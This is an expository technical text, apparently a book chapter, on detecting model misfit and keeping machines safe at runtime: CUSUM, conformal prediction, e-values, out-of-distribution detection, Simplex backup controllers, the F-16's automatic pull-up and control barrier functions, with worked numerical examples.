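Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors separate the estimate of harm from the agent that acts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a system that updates the probabilities of many theories as data arrive, and asks how likely an action is to cause harm according to the true theory, which nobody can identify. If the data really come from the true theory, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The system therefore keeps every theory whose probability is above a threshold α. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

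$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{theories kept}} P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory})$$

The guarantee holds only if the list includes a true theory, so it fails if every theory leaves out the same part of the world. The designer also has to guess the true theory's starting probability to set α. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α must be below 1 in 100,000. Any theory more probable than that can then block an action by predicting harm.

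With so many possible vetoes, a cautious agent may do nothing useful. Inaction may also be unsafe, because a power-grid controller that refuses to act can cause a blackout. Evidence can remove the vetoes, but somebody has to take the action to produce that evidence. Suppose a theory with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 predicts that a new drug harms 10% of patients, while nearly all the remaining probability belongs to theories that predict no harm. The theory's probability falls below 1 in 100,000 after 44 patients have taken the drug safely. If the theory instead predicts harm to 1% of patients, it takes 459 patients. If it predicts harm only to the thousandth patient, 999 safe treatments do not make it less probable.

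## Detecting that the model no longer fits

A designer who relies on pessimism or a stability margin also needs to know when reality has moved outside the limits the method assumes. A monitor checks for this during use by comparing the model's assumptions with measurements, and so repeatedly tests the statistical hypothesis that the model still fits.

### Residuals and the CUSUM test

The simplest quantity to monitor is the residual, the measured outcome minus the predicted one. Suppose a model predicts that a cooling pump will deliver 100 litres a minute, and readings from a healthy pump scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 2 litres. A single reading of 98 is within the normal scatter, but an average of 98 over a hundred readings is strong evidence of wear.

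In the 1920s Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm whenever a single observation falls outside fixed limits. A lower limit of about 92.6 litres for the pump gives an average of one false alarm per 10,000 readings. If wear reduces the flow by 2 litres, only about one reading in 305 falls below that limit. Shewhart's rule is slow to detect small changes because it ignores all earlier observations, as Halme and Koivunen explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026).

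The statistician E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. Let *f*<sub>0</sub> be the probability density of an observation *x<sub>n</sub>* while the model fits, and *f*<sub>1</sub> its density after the change. The test updates a running sum

$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right\}$$

and raises an alarm when *W<sub>n</sub>* exceeds a threshold *b*. If the designer wants to detect a drop of one standard deviation, and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a reading falls short, the logarithm equals *z* − 0.5. A reading of 97 litres adds 1 to the sum, and one of 99.6 subtracts 0.3. While the pump is healthy, the sum stays near zero. Because it can't go below zero, a long healthy period doesn't build up a credit that later signs of wear would first have to use up.

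### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold catches wear sooner but causes more false alarms. Gary Lorden worked out this trade-off in 1971, in what *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of his work, describes as the first theory of its kind. Let γ be the average number of steps between false alarms. For large γ, the shortest possible delay in the worst case is about

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

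where *I* is the KL divergence of *f*<sub>1</sub> from *f*<sub>0</sub>, the average amount that each observation after the change adds to the evidence. CUSUM achieves this delay when γ is large. A threshold of ln γ is enough to keep false alarms at least γ steps apart on average, and after a change the sum climbs towards it by about *I* per step.

When the mean of normally distributed residuals shifts by μ standard deviations, *I* = μ²/2. The table gives the delays for one false alarm per 10,000 readings (ln γ = 9.2).

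| Drop in flow | Information per reading | CUSUM delay from the formula | CUSUM delay with a tuned threshold | Delay with Shewhart's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 litres (1 standard deviation) | 0.5 | 18 | 15 | 305 |
| 0.5 litres (¼ standard deviation) | 0.031 | 295 | 150 | 3,800 |

According to the formula, a drop a quarter as large takes 16 times as long to detect. The tuned delays are shorter because a threshold of ln γ is higher than necessary. For the smaller drop, that threshold would give about one false alarm in 400,000 readings. A designer can use simulation to find the lower threshold that gives one in 10,000.

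The designer has to guess *f*<sub>1</sub>, and a wrong guess weakens the test. A CUSUM designed for a drop of 2 litres would need about 1,400 readings to detect a half-litre drop, because the sum still tends to fall after such a small change. If a burst pipe made the flow rise, the sum would fall even faster. Engineers therefore run several sums side by side, but each one adds false alarms. If 1,000 sensors each give one false alarm per 10,000 steps, together they give one about every ten steps. Raising every threshold by ln 1,000 brings the combined rate back to one per 10,000 steps, but it lengthens the delay in detecting a drop of one standard deviation from 18 steps to 32.

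The false-alarm rate also depends on *f*<sub>0</sub>, which is itself a model. If a healthy pump's readings actually have a standard deviation of 3 litres, the threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm about every 560 readings. Operators may then ignore the alarm, even though the pump and the test both work as designed.

A correct false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee detection. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied the theory to detecting when a language model begins to write things that its source material does not support. He used 2,700 answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages, and allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens (pieces of words). From 33 features of each token, he estimated *I* at 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of ln 100/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. His best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens for the passages they caught, but every detector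 missed more than two-thirds of the marked passages. The delay was 56 to 66 tokens when the misses were counted.

The figure of 1.3 tokens is doubtful because it depends on the assumption that the features are normally distributed, which Itkin found to be a poor fit. The missed passages are more solid evidence because he counted them directly. An unsupported passage lasts about 11 tokens on average, so many passages may end before enough evidence has built up. The false-alarm allowance was already generous, at roughly one false alarm per faultless answer of about 120 tokens.

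### Conformal prediction

CUSUM requires knowing how the residuals are distributed while the model fits. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed from the late 1990s, works without that knowledge. It takes any predictor and calibration cases that the predictor was not trained on, and produces a range guaranteed to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability.

Suppose a program predicts a car's stopping distance. Engineers test it on 99 stops, sort the 99 errors by size, and find that the 90th smallest is 1.8 metres. For the next stop, the program reports its prediction plus or minus 1.8 metres. If the new stop is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error is therefore at least 90%. In general, with *n* calibration cases and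 an allowed miss rate of α, the engineers use the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The predictor can be as bad as one likes. A poor one has large errors, so its ranges are wide, but they still contain the outcome 90% of the time.

For 99% coverage, *k* is 99, so the range depends on the largest error in the set. For 99.9%, *k* would be 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the only valid range is infinite. The engineers would need at least 999 stops for a finite range.

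The 90% is an average over both possible calibration sets and the cases met in use. With 99 calibration cases, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If one stop in ten is on a wet road, coverage could be 50% on wet roads and 94% on dry ones and still be 90% overall. Engineers can calibrate wet and dry stops separately, provided they thought of the distinction and have enough wet stops.

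The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent cases from one distribution meet this condition. If the tyres wear down after calibration, later errors tend to be larger and the condition fails. The guarantee is therefore lost under the distribution shift that a monitor is supposed to catch.

Adaptive versions adjust the range as outcomes arrive. In the version that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the program changes its working miss rate α<sub>*t*</sub> after each case:

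$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, and miss<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the last range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one range in ten misses. Over 10,000 cases, the actual miss rate is within one percentage point of 10% whatever the data, even if someone chooses the outcomes to cause as many misses as possible.

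However, this too is only an average. A program that gives an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty range otherwise also misses 10% of outcomes. The correction comes only after the misses, so it protects later stops but not the first ones on worn tyres.

### Evidence that can be checked at any time

A monitor could instead use the misses as evidence that the model has stopped fitting. Conventional significance tests work poorly for this because the tester must decide beforehand when to look at the data. Running 20 separate tests at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

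An e-value avoids this problem. It is a number, never negative, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. One can think of it as the result of a bet against the model. Suppose the program's designer claims that each range misses with a probability of at most 10%, whatever happened earlier. A sceptic starts with 1 euro and bets everything on each case, so that a miss multiplies the money by 2 and a success multiplies it by 8/9. If the claim is true, the expected multiplier is at most

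$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1$$

so the sceptic can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then limits the chance that the sceptic's money *E<sub>n</sub>* ever reaches a high value:

$$P\left(E_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

The chance of ever reaching 100 euros is at most 1%. The engineers can therefore check the result after every stop, and end the test early or extend it, without weakening the guarantee. The same inequality limits how far a true theory's probability can fall, and Bengio and his co-authors used that limit for their cautious agent.

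If the true miss rate is 30%, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.3 ln 2 + 0.7 ln(8/9), or about 0.126 per case, and the sceptic reaches 100 euros after about 37 cases. At a miss rate of 20%, reaching 100 euros takes about 104 cases.

The guarantee is stricter than CUSUM's because it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it makes detection slower when the model fits well at first. After 1,000 cases with a miss rate of exactly 10%, the sceptic has almost no money left, and a change to 30% then takes about 330 cases to detect. If the sceptic instead replaces the money with a fresh euro whenever it falls below one euro, the method becomes CUSUM, with *W<sub>n</sub>* as the logarithm of the money. It then detects the change quickly but will eventually raise a false alarm.

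### Unfamiliar inputs to neural networks

All these tests need the true outcome, which may arrive too late or not at all. For example, there is usually no feedback on whether a photo classifier's labels were right. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag inputs unlike the training data, using only the input and the network's response to it. It is one way to build the novelty detector that the National Academies committee wants in every learned component.

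The baseline method flags an input when the network's highest class probability is low, which repeats the weakness of the reject option, because networks are often confident about unfamiliar inputs. Other methods use the features that the network computes internally. If *z* is the list of features for an input, *m<sub>c</sub>* their mean for class *c* in the training data and Σ their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is

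$$d(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z-m_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-m_c)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction. If two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 counts as 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

Researchers usually set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure what share of unfamiliar ones it accepts. That share depends greatly on how unfamiliar the images are. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on a network that classifies 91.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The lowest share that any detector accepted was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs and 16.9% on NINCO, a set that researchers had checked carefully to exclude familiar objects.

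Rozumnyi's team then built a harder set from mistakes in ImageNet itself. Each ImageNet validation image is supposed to show one of 1,000 kinds of object, but some show something else, such as a small fish called a Denison barb that is labeled "electric ray". Annotators confirmed 655 such images, and the best detector accepted 65.0% of them as familiar. The set was bound to be hard, because the people who built ImageNet had already mistaken these images for familiar classes. But the reported results also favor the detectors, because the team gave the score of whichever of the 21 did best on each set, and nobody can make that choice before seeing the unfamiliar objects.

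Another approach uses models that compare images with words. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model list about 20 near relatives of each ImageNet class, and flagged an image if it resembled those names more than the names of the 1,000 classes. Every method they could use in practice let through at least 51% of the unfamiliar images. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best model let through 6%. The network's features could separate most of the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, but only if someone had already named the unfamiliar objects, which is close to the paradox that the National Academies committee described.

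Making a classifier more accurate does not always make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved with accuracy up to that of the standard version, then declined slightly. Training techniques that raise accuracy can bring the features of familiar and unfamiliar images closer together. No detector was best for every version, so a developer who retrains a network has to test its detector again.

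For controllers that learn by trial and error, some changes are also easier to detect than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect, but detecting changes in how the lander responds to its controls required a compromise over speed. *ODP-Bench* (2025) covers methods for the related task of estimating how far a model's accuracy has dropped on new data without knowing the right answers. These methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial image corruption, but not for every complex shift in real data.

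### Why no detector works everywhere

These uneven results have a theoretical explanation. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that, in general, no algorithm that learns only from familiar examples can be guaranteed to come close to the best possible detector for whatever unfamiliar inputs appear later, however many examples it is given.

Detection is difficult when the same sensor readings occur in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. Suppose a reading occurs in 1% of familiar situations and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Rejecting it causes fewer errors than accepting it only if more than about 2% of all situations in use are unfamiliar. The training data contain no information about that share or about the 50%, so more training data can't show whether to reject the reading.

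Detection can be impossible even when familiar and new inputs do not overlap. Any finite set of examples has gaps, and an input in a gap may be a familiar kind that happened not to appear, or something new. Whether a detector accepts or rejects that input, it will be wrong in one of these cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that collecting more examples does not always solve this, even with no limit on how many the algorithm can request.

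They also showed that the problem is solvable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then safely accept any input within τ of a training example, and the accepted region grows to cover the familiar inputs as examples accumulate. Nobody can predict how many examples this takes unless the spread of the familiar inputs is also limited.

The benchmark results are consistent with this, since detectors do well on plants but poorly on a fish that resembles another fish. The theorems don't rule out a useful detector for a particular application. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers need different algorithms for different situations. For each application, someone has to argue that the unfamiliar inputs will be far enough from the familiar ones, which the training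 data can't show.

### The operational design domain

Engineers can also list the conditions they designed a system for and check directly whether they hold. Road safety standards call these conditions the operational design domain. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, includes restrictions on place, weather, time of day and type of road. ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for listing the conditions.

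A monitor can check a stated limit without using statistics. If the designers allow an automated driving function only on motorways, in no more than light rain and with at least 150 metres of visibility, the car can compare its map position, rain sensor reading and visibility estimate with those limits. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to recognise when it is about to leave its permitted conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as stopping.

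Aircraft have long had certified limits on speed, altitude and load, with instruments that warn the pilot near some of them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning extends this approach to learned components. Applicants have to define an operational design domain for each component and monitor whether its inputs stay within that domain.

The limits cover only conditions that somebody listed and the machine can measure. A rule that excludes roads with loose gravel is useless if no sensor can recognise gravel. The designers may also have tested low sun and wet roads separately but never together. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. A car can therefore be inside its stated domain and still be in a situation that its model handles badly.

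### Changes that the inputs do not show

A monitor can detect only changes that affect what it measures. The IBM resignation model from the first section relied partly on takeover contracts. When those contracts expire, employees' personnel records look the same as before, so an out-of-distribution detector would not raise an alarm. The change would show only in the resignations. Since the model predicts six months ahead, IBM would get the first complete residuals six months late, and the CUSUM test could add further delay.

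Feedback can also hide a fault. In the Rohrs example, the tracking error shrank while the gain drifted towards instability. A monitor that uses the same camera as the model may also make the same errors as the model.

A car preparing to turn left across traffic may have accurate, well-calibrated predictions for every visible vehicle and still not represent a pedestrian behind a parked van. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model leaves out. They propose that the car creep forward for a better view or wait before committing to the turn. The paper outlines a research direction and doesn't test this idea, but the idea is consistent with the proofs about detection, since moving forward gives the car information that its existing data lacked.

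### Time for a safe response

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official accident report. Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the feature held back any planned braking for one second while it alerted the human driver. She began to brake only after the impact.

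According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, the car finally detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the collision, which would have left 0.2 seconds after the suppression. The site also claims that the software failed to detect that it was outside its operational design domain. This is one commentator's reading, but on any account the alarm came too late for the person it alerted to respond.

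If a dangerous change occurs once in a million steps and a detector gives one false alarm per 10,000 steps, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each real one. Braking hard at every alarm could cause accidents, but waiting is also dangerous. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, and a one-second delay adds another 14.

Designers can avoid this trap by starting from the response. They first work out how long the system can wait and still reach a safe state, and then use the delay formula in reverse to find the false-alarm rate they have to accept:

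$$\gamma \approx e^{\,I \times \text{permitted delay}}$$

If the system can wait ten steps and the change shifts the residuals by one standard deviation, γ is about 150, so false alarms will be frequent. With half the sensor noise, the same change shifts them by two standard deviations, which raises *I* from 0.5 to 2 and, by the formula, γ to nearly 500 million. That figure depends on the extreme tail of the noise distribution and nobody should take it literally, but it suggests that a better sensor helps far more than a better threshold. If no better sensor is available, the designers can make the response milder, for example by slowing the car gently at a weak alarm and braking hard only at a strong one.

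The system must also be able to carry out its response when the alarm comes. Ma and colleagues therefore want it to check continually whether its model applies and whether its backup action is feasible. A car in a tunnel without a hard shoulder can't pull over, and an aircraft low over a city has few places to land. In such places the system has to keep larger margins before any alarm, or stay away until it has a backup controller that works there.

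## Backup controllers and safety filters

An alarm is useful only if something can respond to it in time. In runtime assurance, a trusted component checks an untrusted controller while the machine is running and overrides it when necessary. The untrusted controller may be a neural network, a new software release or a person. Engineers have to prove only that the trusted component is safe, and that component can be much simpler than the controller.

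### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, a simpler controller that engineers can verify stands ready to replace it, and a decision module chooses between them. Sha and his colleagues developed the architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade a plant's control software while the plant was running. Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

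The recovery region is the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the machine back to normal operation without crossing a safety limit. At each check, the decision module predicts what state the machine will be in at the next check if it follows the proposed command. If that state is inside the recovery region, the module lets the command through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible.

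The untrusted controller can therefore be arbitrarily bad without causing an accident, as long as the prediction and the recovery region are correct. But both usually come from the nominal model, so an error in that model can make the switch to the backup controller happen too late.

Engineers can calculate a recovery region with a function like the *V* in the proof for adaptive controllers, by finding the largest ellipsoid of states in which the simple controller always reduces *V*. The true region is rarely an ellipsoid, so this method leaves out many states from which recovery is possible, and the decision module switches to the simple controller earlier than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) instead divide the possible states into small cells. For each cell, they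 calculate bounds on every path the machine could take under the simple controller, and keep the cell if all those paths lead back safely. The calculation took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop, and the decision module on the vehicle then needed only 0.03 milliseconds per check on average.

The module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed control back as soon as the machine re-entered the recovery region, the two controllers might alternate rapidly, so it usually waits until the machine is well inside. Some designers avoid abrupt switches by mixing the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the simple controller near the limit. But a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average of their commands can steer the machine into the post.

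### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, applies the same idea with the pilot as the untrusted controller. Its developers estimated that collisions with the ground accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of pilot deaths. Some of these pilots had become disoriented or concentrated on a target for too long, and others had fainted in a hard turn.

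The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in one recovery manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. The pilot can fly as low as the mission requires as long as the predicted path clears the ground by a set distance. When it no longer does, the system takes over, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

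Its designers worked to three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The second rule ranks above the third because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground deliberately, and a pilot whose aircraft keeps pulling up without need will switch the system off. The second rule therefore requires the system to wait until a pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would already have acted.

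In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a hard turn, and his F-16 rolled over and dived at more than 600 knots. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew home. By early 2019 the developers credited the system with saving seven pilots, and later counts have passed ten. These counts are good evidence that the system works in the kinds of dive it was built for, since an unconscious pilot at low altitude is unlikely to survive without it, but they do not show how often it would fail in other kinds of dive.

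A late switch leaves little room for error in the predicted manoeuvre. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 250 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees. If it pulls 5 g, of which gravity cancels roughly 1 g, it follows a circle with a radius of about 1,590 metres and loses 213 metres of height before it is level. If it can pull only 4 g, it loses 285 metres. A system that expected 5 g and allowed 50 metres of clearance would start the recovery about 22 metres too low. If the recovery starts one second late, the aircraft loses another 125 metres. The clearance has to cover these errors and errors in the map, but every extra metre makes the system more likely to interfere with deliberate low flying.

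### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the untrusted command completely. A safety filter changes it as little as possible, and the usual tool for this is a control barrier function. Let *h* be the distance to the safety limit, which is positive on the safe side. The filter allows any command for which

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

where γ is a positive constant. The machine may approach the limit quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer. If the condition always holds, *h* never falls faster than the curve *h*(0)*e*<sup>−γ*t*</sup>, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

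For example, a robot drives towards a wall, with a limit drawn some distance in front of the wall. Its command is a speed *v* towards the limit, and a negative *v* means reverse. In the nominal model, the distance *h* to the limit falls at exactly the rate *v*, so with γ = 1 per second the filter allows any speed up to *h* metres per second when the robot is *h* metres from the limit. If the robot's planner always commands 2 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the robot is 2 metres from the limit and then slows it gradually.

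Now suppose that the floor slopes and the robot moves towards the wall faster than commanded by an unknown amount *e*. A robust filter assumes an error of up to ε and requires

$$-v - \varepsilon \ge -\gamma h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le \gamma h - \varepsilon$$

If the planner keeps pushing forward, the robot drives at the highest speed the filter allows. The distance then follows

$$\dot h = -(\gamma h - \varepsilon) - e, \qquad \text{and settles at} \qquad h = \frac{\varepsilon - e}{\gamma}$$

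With γ = 1 per second and ε = 0.3 metres per second, a robot with no velocity error stops 0.3 metres short of the limit. If the true error is 0.5 metres per second, it stops 0.2 metres past the limit, where the error cancels the filter's command to reverse at 0.5 metres per second.

| True error *e* | γ = 1, no margin | γ = 1, ε = 0.3 | γ = 5, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at the limit | 0.30 m short | 0.06 m short |
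| 0.3 m/s | 0.30 m past | at the limit | at the limit |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.50 m past | 0.20 m past | 0.04 m past |

The protection therefore weakens gradually once the error exceeds ε, and a designer who expects this can set the limit a little further from the wall. A higher γ also reduces the overshoot, but it makes the robot brake later and harder. At a speed of 2 m/s, the robot must decelerate at 2 m/s² with γ = 1 and at 10 m/s² with γ = 5, which is more than most tyres can manage.

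A filter is also a feedback controller, so delay can make it unstable. If measurements reach the filter more than π/(2γ) seconds late, the robot swings back and forth across the limit by growing amounts. This threshold is 1.57 seconds for γ = 1 and 0.31 seconds for γ = 5. The margin ε doesn't affect it, because ε shifts the point where the robot settles without changing the strength of the feedback.

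### Learning the margin from live data

Designers seldom know the right value of ε. A value large enough for the worst conditions makes the machine slow in ordinary ones, so several groups have tried to estimate ε during operation.

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, fly a 38-gram quadrotor around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A neural network learns the difference between the nominal model and the measured motion, and conformal prediction gives a range for the remaining error. The safety filter runs 100 times a second, the range updates ten times a second, and the network updates twice a second. After the wind changes, the range widens and the filter becomes more cautious until the network adapts. The guarantee requires the forces to vary smoothly and holds only with a chosen probability. A range with 95% coverage that changes ten times a second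 would on average miss the true error once every two seconds. Most of these misses would be harmless, but the coverage figure alone does not give the probability of a safe flight.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a second approach, which starts with a large margin known to be safe and looks for evidence that a smaller one would be enough. At each step, the software measures how far *h* has fallen below the model's prediction and compares this shortfall with a list of candidate margins. Each candidate has an e-value, the kind of betting score described in the last section. In one example, the score grows by 5% when the shortfall stays within the candidate margin and falls by 45% otherwise. After 62 steps in a row within the margin, the score passes 20. If the risk of exceeding the margin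 had been at least 10% at every step, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%.

Such a certificate reflects only past conditions, and the risk may rise when the robot turns a corner or the disturbance changes. The method therefore certifies a candidate at a lower risk level than the designer can accept, which leaves a margin. It stops using a certificate once the risk could have risen by more than this margin, given known limits on how fast the risk can change.

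Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze, with 200 runs for each setting. The table compares it with fixed margins, the adaptive conformal method of Gibbs and Candès, and a related method called quantile tracking. The barrier condition is the discrete-time form of the rule for $\dot h$. A robot that breaks it is approaching an obstacle too fast but does not necessarily collide.

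| Method | Average margin (share of the full one) | Mission time | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% at some step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full margin | 100% | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Certified margin | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Adaptive conformal | 22% | – | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| No margin | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% | – |

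The certified method cut the average margin by 48% and was almost as fast as quantile tracking, yet it kept the risk below the chosen limit in every run. The other two methods are designed only to achieve a correct average over time.

The saving depended on how much the designers already knew. With only general limits on how fast the risk could change, the average margin stayed at 97% of the full one and the robot saved no time. The average fell to 52% only when the limits took account of the shape of nearby walls and cones.

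The accepted risk of 30% per step is also very high. The paper gives an upper bound on the chance of leaving the safe region during a whole run, but with these settings the bound reaches 100% five steps after the first certificate could appear. A lower risk per step would make the bound useful, but certification would take much longer. Finally, the method assumes that the full margin covers every possible error and always leaves a permitted command. It can reduce a margin that is larger than necessary, but it does not protect against errors larger than the original margin.

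### What happens when the mass is wrong

*Learning When to Act*, by Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), simulates a fixed filter whose model is wrong by a known amount. A learned controller balances an inverted pendulum, choosing how hard to push and how long to wait before the next command. Before each command, the filter predicts the pendulum's angle at the end of the wait. If the predicted angle is too large, a linear-quadratic regulator takes over, with the shortest possible wait of 0.05 seconds. The regulator, the prediction and the filter's threshold all assume the nominal mass.

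When the pendulum had 0.7 times its nominal mass, the filter acted on 30% of steps on average. A lighter pendulum moves further for the same push, so the filter's predictions of its movement were too low. The percentage varied a good deal between runs, because the filter hardly acted when the pendulum started near upright and acted persistently when it started at a larger angle. The pendulum stayed up in all 100 runs, but the average wait between commands fell from about 0.40 to 0.25 seconds. At 1.3 times the nominal mass, the filter acted on 5% of steps.

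A simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane was much less sensitive, and its filter intervened on at most 0.2% of steps at either mass. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to its larger safety margin. The filter intervened 9 degrees before the backup would run out of force, compared with 1.9 degrees for the pendulum. This can only partly explain the difference, because the margin mainly determines whether the backup can recover, not how often the filter has to intervene.

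The wrong mass did cause an older method to fail on the lighter pendulum. That method used the same regulator but chose the longest wait that was safe according to the nominal model. The filter's backup used the same wrong model and did not fail, probably because it corrected the pendulum every 0.05 seconds and so depended less on any single prediction. After the learned controller was trained with masses between 0.6 and 1.4 times the nominal mass, the filter no longer had to act at 0.7 times the nominal mass.

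### From simulation to a real vehicle

Jäger and colleagues tested their version of Simplex on a small delivery vehicle that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering for short periods to force the decision module to intervene. The module checked the vehicle every 0.05 seconds. In theory, it needs to predict only one step ahead. This was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the recovery region, and the largest deviation in thousands of runs was 0.98 metres.

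Those equations leave out wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond. The team then tried longer predictions, first in a more realistic simulation and then on the vehicle. The table gives the largest deviation on circular paths.

| Prediction | Realistic simulation | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
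| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |

Ten steps looked best in the realistic simulation. On the vehicle, ten steps were enough when the module used either of two backup controllers alone, but when it could switch between them, the vehicle broke the 1-metre limit three times. Only 15 steps kept the vehicle within the limit in every test.

A longer prediction adds a safety margin in time because the module switches earlier, which compensates for motors that respond late. But the formal proof covers only the simplified equations, and the figure of 15 came from trial and error on one vehicle and one kind of path. In a final test, the team let a neural network drive an urban route and set the prediction to 12 steps, a value not used in the circular tests. The vehicle stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in all three runs, though the network needed only brief correction. Jäger and colleagues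 propose including slip and motor delay in the original calculation, which would remove the need to account for those two effects by trial and error.

### When no safe command exists

A filter can only choose among commands that the machine can carry out. The robot at the wall survived an error of 0.3 metres per second because it could reverse. If it could not reverse, the filter would command it to stop 0.3 metres before the limit, and the slope would carry it over the limit one second later.

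The filter's condition can also be impossible to meet when a safe command does exist. Most machines control acceleration rather than speed, so a command changes $\dot h$ only after some time. Pan and colleagues use a standard extension that applies the barrier rule twice. With γ = 1 both times, it requires

$$\ddot h + 2\dot h + h \ge 0$$

A robot 3 metres from the limit and moving at 2 metres per second must then brake at 1 metre per second squared. If its brakes can deliver only 0.8, no command satisfies the filter, although the robot could stop within 2.5 metres. A designer can avoid this by including the stopping distance in the definition of *h*, which requires a correct value for the maximum braking deceleration.

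Larger margins make the problem worse. Suppose the robot is between two walls, 0.2 metres from the limit on each side, and the filter uses γ = 1 and ε = 0.3. The robot must then move away from both limits at 0.1 metres per second or more, which is impossible. With ε = 0.1, it could stand still. When no command satisfies both limits, software that searches for the best command will report a failure, so the designer has to decide in advance what the machine should do. Stopping is a reasonable default for a slow robot, but not for an aircraft.

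### A backup with the same mistake

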